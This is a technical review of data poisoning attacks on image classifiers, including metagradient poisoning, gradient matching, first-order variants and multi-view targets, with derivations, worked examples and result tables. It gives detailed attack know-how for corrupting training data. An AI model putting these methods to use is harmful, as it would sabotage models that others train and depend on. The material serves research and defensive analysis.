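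The amount of computation was only part of the difficulty. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. The exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the data. If the outcome of training changes abruptly as the data change, the gradient is no guide to the effect of a change large enough to matter. More precise arithmetic would not fix this, though it would fix the numerical error that Huang and colleagues gave as a reason to stop after two steps.

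Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the training. They tested each training procedure by running it on the original data, then with a small perturbation, then with twice that perturbation, and checking whether the weights moved in the same direction both times. They call procedures that pass this test metasmooth. Wider networks did better, as did networks with average pooling instead of max pooling, normalisation layers before the activation functions and a scaled-down output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly and made the gradients useful.

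They then used the gradients in an indiscriminate poisoning attack, in which the attacker replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to make the model as inaccurate as possible on all test images. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same conditions. The attack was also not clean-label, since the attacker could choose the labels and change the pixels by any amount that kept the images valid.

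An attacker cannot make a victim adopt a metasmooth procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues also added the finished poisons to the training set of a standard network. Its accuracy still dropped from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the attacker needs smooth training only on the surrogate. Engstrom and colleagues also drew new random weights and a new order of images for every update of the poisons, which guards against overfitting to one run, as MetaPoison's reinitialised surrogates do. The result weakens the old suggestion that deep networks resist poisoning, which came from back-gradient optimisation's failure at the same aim, though Engstrom and colleagues used two and a half times the share of poisons.

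The experiment does not settle whether full-run gradients would work for clean-label targeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues regard indiscriminate poisoning as the harder goal, which suggests that these gradients would also work against a single target. But their attacker had freedoms that a clean-label attacker lacks, and they did not test a bound of 8 or 16 per pixel with unchanged labels. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), published six months later, still describes the clean-label targeted problem as hard to solve directly, which is now a better description than "intractable".

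Later work supports the accuracy of these gradients. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that metagradients predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly, which influence functions failed to do for deep networks.

How far to look ahead remains a practical choice. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), which uses metagradients to generate training text for a chosen purpose, found that looking ahead several steps helped in some experiments, and used a single step with a larger model. It also found that data generated by simulating training with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, worked, while data generated by simulating plain gradient descent failed even when the final model was trained with Adam. To handle bigger models, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates through segments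 of the training run instead of the whole run.

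## Attacks that match gradients

If an attacker could flip labels, a copy of the target under the adversarial label would be enough, because the victim's loss on that copy is the adversarial loss. Geiping and colleagues start from this thought experiment. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabelled copy, but the copy would influence training only through the gradient it contributes, so other images that contribute the same gradient would have the same effect. The attacker therefore alters ordinary dog photographs until, with their correct label "dog", they produce the parameter gradient that the bird photograph would produce if its label were "dog":

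$$\nabla A(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta,\Delta_i)$$

Here $A$ is the adversarial loss, $P$ is the number of poisons, and $\ell_i(\theta,\Delta_i)$ is the loss on poison $i$ under its correct label. If this held at all the parameters the victim passes through in training, every step that lowered the loss on the poisons would also lower the adversarial loss.

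### Direction without size

Geiping and colleagues considered this condition impossible to meet throughout training, because the size of gradients changes dramatically as a network learns. Suppose a trained network gives an untouched dog photograph a 99% probability of being a dog and gives the target bird 1%. An example's last-layer gradient scales with the probability given to the wrong classes, which is 0.01 for the dog photograph and 0.99 for the bird under the label "dog", so the bird's gradient is about a hundred times larger. At the start of training, the network gives both photographs similar probabilities of being a dog, so the two gradients are about the same size.

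The attacker therefore matches only the direction. Write $g_t = \nabla A(\theta)$ for the target's gradient and $g_p = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta,\Delta_i)$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker chooses the perturbations that minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to point in the right direction, so the individual poisons can differ. The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the feature extractor.

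### One trained network and the poisons alone

The attacker trains or downloads a single network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. To update the poisons, the attacker computes the two gradients, differentiates the objective with respect to the poisons' pixels, and clips any change beyond $\varepsilon$. The objective does not include the clean images, so computation grows with the number of poisons rather than the size of the training set. In MetaPoison, by contrast, every look-ahead step includes the clean images.

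The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly what else the victim will train on. Geiping and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by removing a random part of the victim's training data, including some of the poisons. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half of the data removed and in 60% with 70% removed. When the attacker's own network had also trained on only part of the data, the rates were 80% and 60%. Five runs are too few to tell whether these rates really differ.

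In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Geiping and colleagues computed poisons on a single network, and the attack succeeded every time against victims with new random weights. They used no data augmentation in computing the poisons or training the victims. The result is surprising because Huang and colleagues had found poisons computed on one surrogate ineffective. The two groups used different pixel bounds and different searches, so comparing their results does not show which difference mattered.

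### What alignment guarantees

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about a victim who uses plain gradient descent. First, a training step also lowers the adversarial loss if the gradients of the training loss and the adversarial loss are less than 90 degrees apart and the step is short enough. Second, if the gradients stay aligned, training converges to a point where the gradient of the adversarial loss is zero.

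In symbols, let $R$ be the training loss on the poisoned set, $\alpha_k$ the size of step $k$, and $c_k$ the cosine between $\nabla A(\theta_k)$ and $\nabla R(\theta_k)$. Let $L$ limit how fast $\nabla A$ can change as the parameters move. A standard inequality then gives

$$A(\theta_{k+1}) \;\le\; A(\theta_k) \;-\; \alpha_k\, c_k\, \|\nabla A(\theta_k)\|\,\|\nabla R(\theta_k)\| \;+\; \frac{L}{2}\,\alpha_k^2\, \|\nabla R(\theta_k)\|^2$$

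The second term on the right is what the attacker gains because the step points partly in the right direction. The third is the most that curvature can take back. The gain outweighs the loss whenever, for some fixed $\beta < 1$,

$$\alpha_k L \;<\; \beta\, c_k\, \frac{\|\nabla A(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla R(\theta_k)\|}$$

(The printed proposition has the fraction upside down, but the proof leads to this version.) The second part is that if $c_k$ stays above a fixed positive number from some step onwards, $\nabla A(\theta_k)$ tends to zero.

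The first part is sound, but the second needs a condition that the proposition lacks. Suppose a model has one parameter, the training loss is $\theta^2/2$, the adversarial loss is $(\theta+1)^2/2$, and training starts at $\theta = 1$. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves $\theta$, so $\theta$ stays positive and approaches 0. The gradients, $\theta$ and $\theta + 1$, also stay positive, so their cosine is always 1. The adversarial loss falls from 2 towards 0.5, which is consistent with the first part. But the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to 1, and $\theta$ never gets near $-1$, where that loss is at its minimum. The proof doesn't account for such cases because it substitutes the largest permitted step for the actual one.

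The proposition omits the condition that the training gradient must not vanish while the adversarial gradient is still large. A network that fits its training set well ends up with a very small training gradient, so the victim may finish training before the prediction changes, even though perfect alignment guarantees progress towards the adversarial label.

### Alignment over a training run

The proposition assumes alignment at nearly every training step, but the attacker enforces it only at the weights of one finished network. The victim's network starts from random weights and may never come close to the weights the attacker used. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that alignment throughout the victim's training is their strongest assumption, but argue that it can carry over from one set of weights to another. If the attacker could change pixels without limit, they note, the best poison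 would be the target itself, because its gradient under the label "dog" is the right one at any weights. A bound of 8 or 16 is far from unlimited, so the argument makes some carry-over plausible without indicating how much.

A second gap between the proposition and the attack is that the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, while the attacker aligns only the poisons' share of it. Suppose the clean images on average push the target away from the adversarial label. With a 1% budget, the average poison must then push toward that label more than 99 times as hard to outweigh them. This is easier late in training, when the network fits the clean images well and their gradients are small.

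Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment directly. They trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and one on clean data, and in each epoch they averaged the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each training batch. Early in training, the average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive to the end for the poisoned network but turned negative for the clean one, which means ordinary training pushes the target away from the adversarial label. The poisoned network's batches contain clean images as well as poisons, so the measurement addresses both gaps.

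It is good evidence for the mechanism but does not confirm the premise. The proposition requires alignment at each step, and an average over an epoch can be positive while many steps point the wrong way. At a 1% budget, more than a quarter of batches of 128 images contain no poison. Steps with large gradients also move the network further, but an average of cosines counts all steps equally. Geiping and colleagues also could not properly check the condition on step size, because nobody knows $L$ for a deep network, so they had to assume that $\alpha_k L$ is about 1.

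Other results suggest that the choice of weights matters more as the pixel bound gets tighter. At a bound of 16, the attack worked well even when the attacker's network had trained for only 20 epochs. At a bound of 8, success kept rising with further training. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) addresses the dependence on one set of weights more directly. Its method searches near the trained weights for the point where the poisons work worst, then improves the poisons for that point, so that they are more likely to still work after retraining. But the search covers only nearby weights of the same architecture, and a victim who trains from scratch can end up with weights much further away.

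### Random crops and mirror images

Most victims augment their data by shifting and mirroring images, which may disrupt a perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions. Geiping and colleagues tested this effect on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and a bound of 16. They drew ten cases at random, each with its own target, target class and adversarial label. For each case, they computed one poisoned training set and trained eight victim models on it from new random weights. Earlier papers had mostly used fixed pairs of classes, such as birds and dogs, which can misrepresent the overall success rate.

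| Attacker's networks | Attacker anticipates augmentation | Victim augments | Attack success rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% (0) |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% (12.3) |
| 8 | no | no, as printed | 78.75% (11.8) |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% (6.1) |

When the victim augmented the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. The attacker reversed most of that drop by applying random shifts and reflections to the poisons during the search and differentiating through these transformations, which favours perturbations that work in many positions.

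The row with eight networks probably contains a misprint. It lists a victim that did not augment its data, but a single network had already reached 100% against such a victim, and seven more should not make the attack worse. Geiping and colleagues also say the table shows that anticipated augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight networks, which makes sense only if the victim in that row did augment. If so, the ensemble raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%. The difference between this and the 91.25% reached by anticipating augmentation is smaller than its standard error, so the two methods may be equally good. Anticipating augmentation takes far less computation, because the attacker trains one network instead of eight.

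Validation accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of its normal value. Stopping the search after a fifth of the usual updates reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 40%, which fits the view that the attack depends on how closely the gradients align. In the same framework, gradient matching did better than feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and MetaPoison against an 18-layer network trained from scratch.

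### ImageNet from scratch

Because the attacker needs only one trained network, Geiping and colleagues could use publicly available ImageNet models instead of training their own. With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the attack succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues report that theirs was the first poisoning attack to cause a chosen misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. The attack also worked on larger networks such as ResNet-34, and in one of five runs it changed the top prediction of a commercial cloud service's model.

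The 80% is less precise than the CIFAR-10 figures. Geiping and colleagues again used ten random cases, such as an otter to be classified as a Labrador retriever, but trained only one victim for each. The attack succeeded in eight of the ten cases, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. This shows that the attack works at this scale, but ten trials are too few for fine comparisons between budgets or architectures.

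The budget can also be a large share of a single class. All the base images come from the class of the adversarial label, which holds only about 0.1% of the photographs in ImageNet. A budget of 0.05% therefore means altering about half of the training photographs of Labrador retrievers, and 0.1% means altering nearly all of them. The share of the class is more informative for a defender than the share of the dataset, since an attacker who can supply 0.05% of a dataset may not be able to supply half of one class.

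### The same push from ordinary gradients

To update the poisons, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which takes more computation than an ordinary backward pass. Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (2021), avoid this. They first work out the small parameter change that would move the network towards the adversarial label:

$$\delta = -a\,\nabla A(\theta)$$

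with a small positive constant $a$. Training will tend to produce this change if the loss on the poisons is lower at $\theta + \delta$ than at $\theta$. The attacker therefore computes the pixel gradient of the poisons' loss at both points and moves the pixels against the difference. With $M$ for the mixed derivatives of that loss with respect to parameters and pixels, a first-order expansion gives

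$$-\big[\nabla_x \ell(\theta+\delta) - \nabla_x \ell(\theta)\big] \;\approx\; -M^\top \delta \;=\; a\,M^\top \nabla A(\theta)$$

The expression on the right is $a$ times the pixel gradient of $\langle \nabla_\theta \ell, \nabla A\rangle$, so moving the pixels this way raises the dot product between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient. This method computes two ordinary gradients instead of the derivative of a gradient. Unlike the cosine, the dot product also grows when the poisons' gradient gets longer.

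Zheng and Li describe their attack as an approximation of a second-order one with guaranteed performance. They prove that, to first order, a small pixel change in the direction $M^\top \nabla A$ does not raise the adversarial loss after one step of plain gradient descent from known weights. This guarantee doesn't extend to a victim's whole training run.

They used eight surrogate networks and kept training them between updates, so the poisons were not fitted to a single set of weights. In their timings with 500 poisons, one update took 36 seconds per network on VGG-13 and 48 seconds on ResNet-20, about half the time MetaPoison needed. They did not compare their attack with that of Geiping and colleagues, which had already removed most of MetaPoison's computation by other means.

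When the surrogates had the same architecture as the victims, the attack made victims classify a bird as a dog in 88 of 90 trials. These trials used three target birds for each of three architectures, with ten victims per target. When the surrogates had a different architecture, the attack succeeded in 146 of 180 trials. Nine targets is a small sample, given how much success varies between targets.

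The poisons also carried a 10% overlay of the target. Zheng and Li had objected to the 30% overlay that Shafahi and colleagues used, because it makes pictures look abnormal. But a 10% overlay can still change a pixel by about 25, on top of the usual perturbation of 8 or 16 and a colour shift of about 5. Zheng and Li report no trials of the bird attack without the overlay, so how much it helped is unknown. They left it out of a self-concealment attack on aeroplanes, which is an easier aim, and about 97% of victims then misclassified the target at a pixel bound of 16.

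Zheng and Li also attacked a network traffic classifier that reads each packet as a small greyscale image, with one pixel per byte. The classifier mislabelled an average of 8.3 to 10 of the 10 target packets in each class. But the attacker could change each byte by up to 30% of its range. Changes that large could well corrupt a packet, and it is unclear in what sense a corrupted packet's label is still correct.

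### Targets photographed from new angles

Gradient matching extends easily to several targets, because the attacker can align the poisons with the average of the targets' gradients. The targets then share the available poisons, and in tests by Geiping and colleagues at a 1% budget, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. They chose the targets at random, so the gradients had little in common. Several photographs of one object should have more similar gradients.

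An attacker who wants a particular car misclassified usually can't know from which angle a camera will see it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*. When they matched the gradient of a single photograph of a car, the attack worked for nearby viewpoints and largely failed for the others. Using ten photographs from different angles helped, but they argued that the cosine objective could still be improved because it ignores the gradients' size.

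A training step along $-g_p$ lowers the loss on a photograph with adversarial gradient $g$ by roughly $\eta\,\langle g, g_p\rangle$, where $g_p$ is the poisons' gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Doubling the length of $g_p$ without changing its direction doubles this drop, both for the known photographs and for every unseen one whose gradient points broadly the same way. Correctly labelled images have small gradients in a trained network, and the cosine objective does not make them larger. Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a proposition, but like Zheng and Li's, it covers only one step and neglects higher-order terms. It explains why longer gradients should strengthen the attack in general, but only indirectly why the attack should work better on unseen views.

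The obvious way to include size is to minimise the squared distance between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues had already tried this for single targets. On a normal ResNet-18 it lowered the success rate from 91% to 61%, but on versions with less than a quarter of the usual width it beat the cosine. Now let $g_p$ be the average poison gradient and $c$ its cosine with $g_t$. The squared distance is

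$$\|g_p - g_t\|^2 \;=\; \|g_t\|^2 \;-\; 2c\,\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\| \;+\; \|g_p\|^2$$

For a fixed positive $c$, the squared distance is smallest when $\|g_p\| = c\,\|g_t\|$, where it equals $(1-c^2)\,\|g_t\|^2$. Minimising it therefore lengthens the poisons' gradient as long as that gradient is shorter than $c\,\|g_t\|$. But the attacker gains little from this when the alignment is poor. At $c = 0.1$, even a poison gradient of the best length makes the squared distance only 1% smaller than with no poison gradient at all.

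Chen and colleagues multiplied the two objectives together. Minimising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the logarithms, so a 1% reduction in either factor has the same effect. This avoids the need to balance the cosine term, which is at most 2, against a squared distance that usually exceeds 10,000 on ResNet-18. They also tried rescaling the distance and adding the two terms, but this did slightly worse in most settings.

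The main test used 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full rotation. The attacker received ten photographs of a car, and success was measured on the remaining photographs of that car. On CIFAR-10, the poisoning budget was 1% and the perturbation bound was 16, with ten random repetitions of eight victims each. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the budget was 0.5% and the bound was 8.

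| Victim and data | Direction only | Squared distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 68% | 82% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 48% | 17% | 56% |

Without poisons, at most about 1% of the photographs received the adversarial label. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 19.49% over direction alone, which is the average difference in percentage points across the four CIFAR-10 networks. More than half of it comes from the small convolutional network, where squared distance alone does almost as well as the product. On the other three networks the average gain is about 11 points. The last row supports the product most strongly, because squared distance alone fails badly there while the product still beats the cosine. Poor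 alignment on the harder dataset could explain that failure, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The attack's success depended on whether the attacker and the victim each used data augmentation. With the cosine objective, success on the cars was 82% when both augmented, 39% when only the victim did or neither did, and 12% when only the attacker did. Augmenting the known photographs of the target also lowered the success rate. Shifting and mirroring a photograph evidently does not imitate the effect of moving a camera around a car.

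Chen and colleagues also tested changes of viewpoint, background and lighting by photographing five household and office objects, such as a cup and a laptop, in two scenes. The attacker received 20 pictures of each object, and the attack succeeded on 55% of the remaining pictures. On the full ImageNet dataset, they report success rates of 99% for the cars and 100% for these objects, but each figure comes from a single trial. The results weaken the objection that these attacks work only on one image file. The attacker still needs a varied set of photographs of the object, and success fell when fewer were available.

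Chen and colleagues also retrained the attacker's network on the current poisons several times during the search, so that the alignment would hold at weights closer to the victim's. More retraining helped on the cars. On a standard test with single-image targets, it lowered the success rate on ResNet-18 from 52% to 38%, and they don't explain why. Following the victim's training more closely therefore doesn't always help, even though the method's main theoretical weakness is that it matches gradients at one set of weights, while the victim's weights change throughout training.

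### Easy and hard targets

Published success rates for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 differ widely. Geiping and colleagues report 91% at a bound of 16, while *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports 35% over 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. The choice of targets alone can produce large differences, as the September 2026 version of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* shows. Its experiment covered 100 aeroplane images, each attacked with all nine possible adversarial labels, using a 1% budget and eight victims per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to that average. In 59% of attacks, all eight victims gave the target the adversarial label, while in 17%, fewer than 40% of the victims did. Most of Geiping and colleagues' experiments used ten random targets, and a sample that small can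 easily include too many that are easy to attack or too many that are hard.

The researchers then looked for a way to predict which targets are hard to attack without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often, over all epochs, the networks classified each test image correctly. Gradient matching succeeded in 47% of trials on the 50 aeroplanes most often classified correctly and in 94% on the 50 least often classified correctly. A target that clean networks learn early and rarely get wrong is evidently harder to attack. A single network's final confidence did not predict this difficulty, since it was close to 100% for both hard and easy targets.

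The score works better for picking out extremes than for ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the attack's success rate was only −0.14. The lowest-scoring group also includes images that clean networks misclassify anyway, sometimes as the adversarial label, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. The score failed on TinyImageNet, where the lowest-scoring targets were harder to attack than the others. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images.

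The score also says nothing about which adversarial label is easiest to reach. For birds, the average success rate ranged from 60% to 84% depending on the label. To predict this, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes a quantity that follows directly from the idea of gradient matching. Starting from a clean network, it is the length of the shortest single step along the negative adversarial gradient after which the network gives the target the adversarial label:

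$$\min\{\eta > 0 : \text{the network with parameters } \theta - \eta\,\nabla A(\theta) \text{ gives } x^t \text{ the label } y^{\text{adv}}\}$$

If poisons push the victim in that direction, a target that needs a longer step should be harder to attack. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (all but cats and horses), the adversarial label with the lowest success rate did need a longer step than the one with the highest.

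Differences between targets matter most when little of the training set is poisoned. With 1% poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 96% of the time on the highest-scoring dog images and 99% of the time on the lowest-scoring. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%.

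## How the four rules are related

Unrolled training, influence functions and gradient matching all compare $g_t$, the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the parameters, with $g_p$, the gradient of the loss on a poison under its correct label. Feature matching doesn't use parameter gradients, but it still matches them in the last layer of a network.

### Three scores for one poison

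Suppose the attacker looks ahead a single training step, $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla R(\theta_0)$. To first order, the adversarial loss after that step is

$$A(\theta_1) \approx A(\theta_0) - \alpha\, g_t^\top \nabla R(\theta_0)$$

The training gradient $\nabla R$ is an average over all $N$ images, and the perturbations change only the poisons' terms in that average. Each poison therefore changes the adversarial loss by about $-\frac{\alpha}{N}\,g_t^\top g_p$, so the attacker wants $g_t^\top g_p$ to be as large as possible.

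The inner product of the two gradients equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and gradient matching keeps only the cosine. The influence score puts the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. It is Koh and Liang's formula with the sign reversed, because the attacker wants the adversarial loss to fall.

The pixel updates differ in a similarly simple way. Write $M_p$ for the derivative of $g_p$ with respect to the poison's pixels. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient of each score is $M_p^\top v$, and only the vector $v$ changes:

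| Rule | Score | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| One unrolled step | $g_t^\top g_p$ | $g_t$ |
| Influence | $g_t^\top H^{-1} g_p$ | $H^{-1}g_t$ |
| Gradient matching | $c = \dfrac{g_t^\top g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$ | $\dfrac{1}{\lVert g_p\rVert}\left(\dfrac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert} - c\,\dfrac{g_p}{\lVert g_p\rVert}\right)$ |

The vector in the last row is perpendicular to $g_p$, so an attacker who follows it has no incentive to lengthen the poison's gradient, only to rotate it towards the target's.

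If the training loss has the same curvature $h$ in every direction, $H^{-1}$ only divides by $h$, so influence ranks poisons exactly as the inner product does. If all poisons have gradients of the same length, the cosine also ranks them as the inner product does. Neither condition holds in a typical trained network. Unequal lengths can change the order of the poisons, but the cosine and the inner product always have the same sign. Unequal curvature can give influence the opposite sign from the inner product, so a poison can be helpful to the attacker by one score and harmful by the other.

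The comparison also assumes one poison and one set of weights, which simplifies both gradient matching and the look-ahead of Huang and colleagues.

People who trace a model's behaviour back to its training data use the same three scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) treats all three as special cases of one procedure, which makes a model unlearn some data and measures how much its loss on a test set rises.

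### From one step to a finished run

The inner product and the influence score are the two ends of a single family. Give a poison a small extra weight in the loss and let the victim take $K$ steps near a minimum, where the Hessian hardly changes. The resulting fall in the adversarial loss is proportional to

$$g_t^\top\,\big(I - (I-\alpha H)^K\big)\,H^{-1}\, g_p$$

For $K=1$ this is $\alpha\, g_t^\top g_p$. If the curvature is positive and the step size is small enough, the power of $(I-\alpha H)$ vanishes as $K$ grows, leaving the influence score. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) derives the matrix in this expression for segments of a training run. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) reviews an equivalent result by Lorraine and colleagues, in which unrolling $K$ steps from a converged solution gives the first $K$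 terms of a series for the inverse Hessian. For training on random batches, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and how training settles.

The two can differ far from a minimum because unrolling does not rely on convergence, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out.

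Stopping after $K$ steps also resembles damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature. In a direction with curvature $h$, damped influence weights the product of the two gradients by $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1/(\alpha K)$, this weight is close to the $K$-step weight when $h$ is either very small or large. An attacker who damps heavily therefore computes something close to the one-step inner product.

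### A worked example

A logistic regression on two frozen features is enough to make the scores disagree. The numbers are invented for illustration. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the current weights are $w = (1,0)$, and the target has features $(2,1)$ and adversarial label $-1$. An example with features $\phi$ and label $-1$ has the gradient

$$\sigma(w\cdot\phi)\,\phi, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

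where $\sigma(w\cdot\phi)$ is the probability that the model gives the label $+1$. For the target this probability is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, so $g_t = (1.76,\,0.88)$. Let the Hessian be diagonal, with curvature 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The rest of the training data then resist a change in the first weight ten times as strongly as one in the second.

All poisons carry the label $-1$:

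| Poison | Features | Distance to target's features | Inner product | Cosine | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | 2.24 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 8.81 |
| B | (1, −1) | 2.24 | 0.64 | 0.32 | −5.15 |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 2.01 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Exact collision | (2, 1) | 0 | 3.88 | 1 | 10.86 |

The cosine ignores the gradient's length. Poison C's gradient points in exactly the right direction, so its cosine equals that of the exact collision, but the gradient is so short that one training step on C has a sixteenth of the effect of a step on the exact collision. Chen and colleagues lengthened the poisons' gradients for this reason.

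Poison B has a positive inner product and a positive cosine, but its influence score is negative. Its gradient is $(0.73,\,-0.73)$, so a training step of size $\alpha$ lowers the first weight by $0.73\alpha$ and raises the second by the same amount. The target's score, $2w_1 + w_2$, changes by $-1.46\alpha + 0.73\alpha = -0.73\alpha$, which moves the target towards the adversarial label.

If training continues to the new minimum, the second weight moves ten times as far as the first, because the other data constrain the first more. Upweighting poison B by a small $\epsilon$ lowers the first weight by $0.73\epsilon$ and raises the second by $7.31\epsilon$. The target's score changes by $-1.46\epsilon + 7.31\epsilon = +5.85\epsilon$, away from the adversarial label. Poison A avoids this problem because it lowers the second weight, which moves more easily. A and B are equally far from the target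 in feature space, so feature distance cannot distinguish them.

The right score to use for B depends on how long the victim trains. With a step size of 0.5, the $K$-step formula is positive for the first four steps and negative from the fifth, so B would still score as useful under a two-step look-ahead. Damping has a similar effect, since any $\lambda$ above 0.8 makes B's influence score positive. The harmful 7s that Koh and Liang found among their training digits were cases like B.

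The example assumes that the Hessian is known exactly and stays the same throughout training, so it does not show that influence is the better rule for deep networks.

### Why a collision works with frozen features

The last row of the table is a special case of a general fact about the last layer. Let $W$ be that layer's weight matrix, $p$ the vector of class probabilities it produces for an image, and $y$ the vector with 1 for the image's label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the usual classification loss is

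$$\nabla_W\,\ell = (p - y)\,\phi(x)^\top$$

or the prediction error times the feature vector. This is a standard identity, which *Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024), a paper on recurrent networks, also writes out.

In a perfect feature collision, the poison and the target have the same feature vector. The poison's label is the adversarial label, so its loss $\ell$ and the adversarial loss $A$ are the same function of the last layer's weights $W$, and $\nabla_W \ell = \nabla_W A$ at every $W$. If the victim trains only the last layer, the poison therefore has exactly the same effect as a copy of the target with the adversarial label. Gradient matching aims for less, since it matches only the gradient's direction at one set of weights.

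The core of this argument appears in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), which states that a linear layer's gradient is proportional to the features, so making the features similar aligns the gradients. Geiping and colleagues had already reported a remark by Hong and colleagues that earlier poisoning methods might align gradients as a side effect.

The match stops at the last layer. Take a simplified network in which the feature vector is $\phi(x) = V a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the output of the layers underneath and $V$ is a weight matrix. The gradient of the loss with respect to $V$ is

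$$\nabla_V\,\ell = \delta\, a(x)^\top, \qquad \delta = W^\top(p-y)$$

A collision makes $\delta$ equal for the poison and the target, but it does not make $a(x)$ equal, because $V$ can map different inputs to the same feature vector. If the victim takes a step of size $\alpha$ on the poison alone and changes only $V$, the two feature vectors move by different amounts:

$$\text{poison: } -\alpha\,\lVert a(x^p)\rVert^2\,\delta \qquad\qquad \text{target: } -\alpha\,\big(a(x^t)\cdot a(x^p)\big)\,\delta$$

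The target moves with the poison only to the extent that their activations in the lower layers overlap. If the overlap $a(x^t)\cdot a(x^p)$ is a third of $\lVert a(x^p)\rVert^2$, the target moves a third as far as the poison. Their features then no longer collide, and their gradients in the last layer no longer match either.

This agrees with what Shafahi and colleagues saw when they let all layers train. A single poisoned frog image moved back toward the other frogs in feature space, away from the target aeroplane. It also suggests why the faint overlay helped, since copying part of the target into the poison's pixels should increase their overlap in the lower layers. In a victim network trained from scratch, the poison and target don't collide to begin with, because the attacker computed the collision in a different feature extractor.

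Matching the gradient in every layer is far more demanding. Geiping and colleagues cite their earlier work on reconstructing private training images, in which minimising the same cosine without a pixel bound could recover the original image. A full gradient can therefore come close to identifying an image, while many different images can share a feature vector. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, ResNet-18 produces a feature vector with 512 entries and a full gradient with about 11 million.

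Yang and colleagues use this difference in dimension to explain how many poisons an attack needs. They looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisons that still made the attack succeed. It contained about 90% of the poisons when the victim trained only the last layer, but 8% when the victim trained from scratch. They explain that small perturbations can bring most images close to the target's features but only a few close to its full gradient. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the poisons came from Bullseye Polytope in the first case and from gradient matching in the second. The poisons left out of a small subset may also be redundant rather than ineffective on their own.

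### A condition on the finished classifier

The inner product, the cosine and the influence score all describe how a poison pushes the parameters, but they do not guarantee that the push is large enough to change the target's label. For example, fitting poison A requires only a negative second weight. The weights $(1,\,-0.5)$ meet this requirement but still give the target a score of 1.5, so it keeps its original label.

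The convex polytope condition of Zhu and colleagues instead concerns the outcome of training. If the target lies inside the convex hull of the poisons, any linear classifier that fits all the poisons must misclassify the target. The condition does not involve gradients, step size, starting point or curvature.

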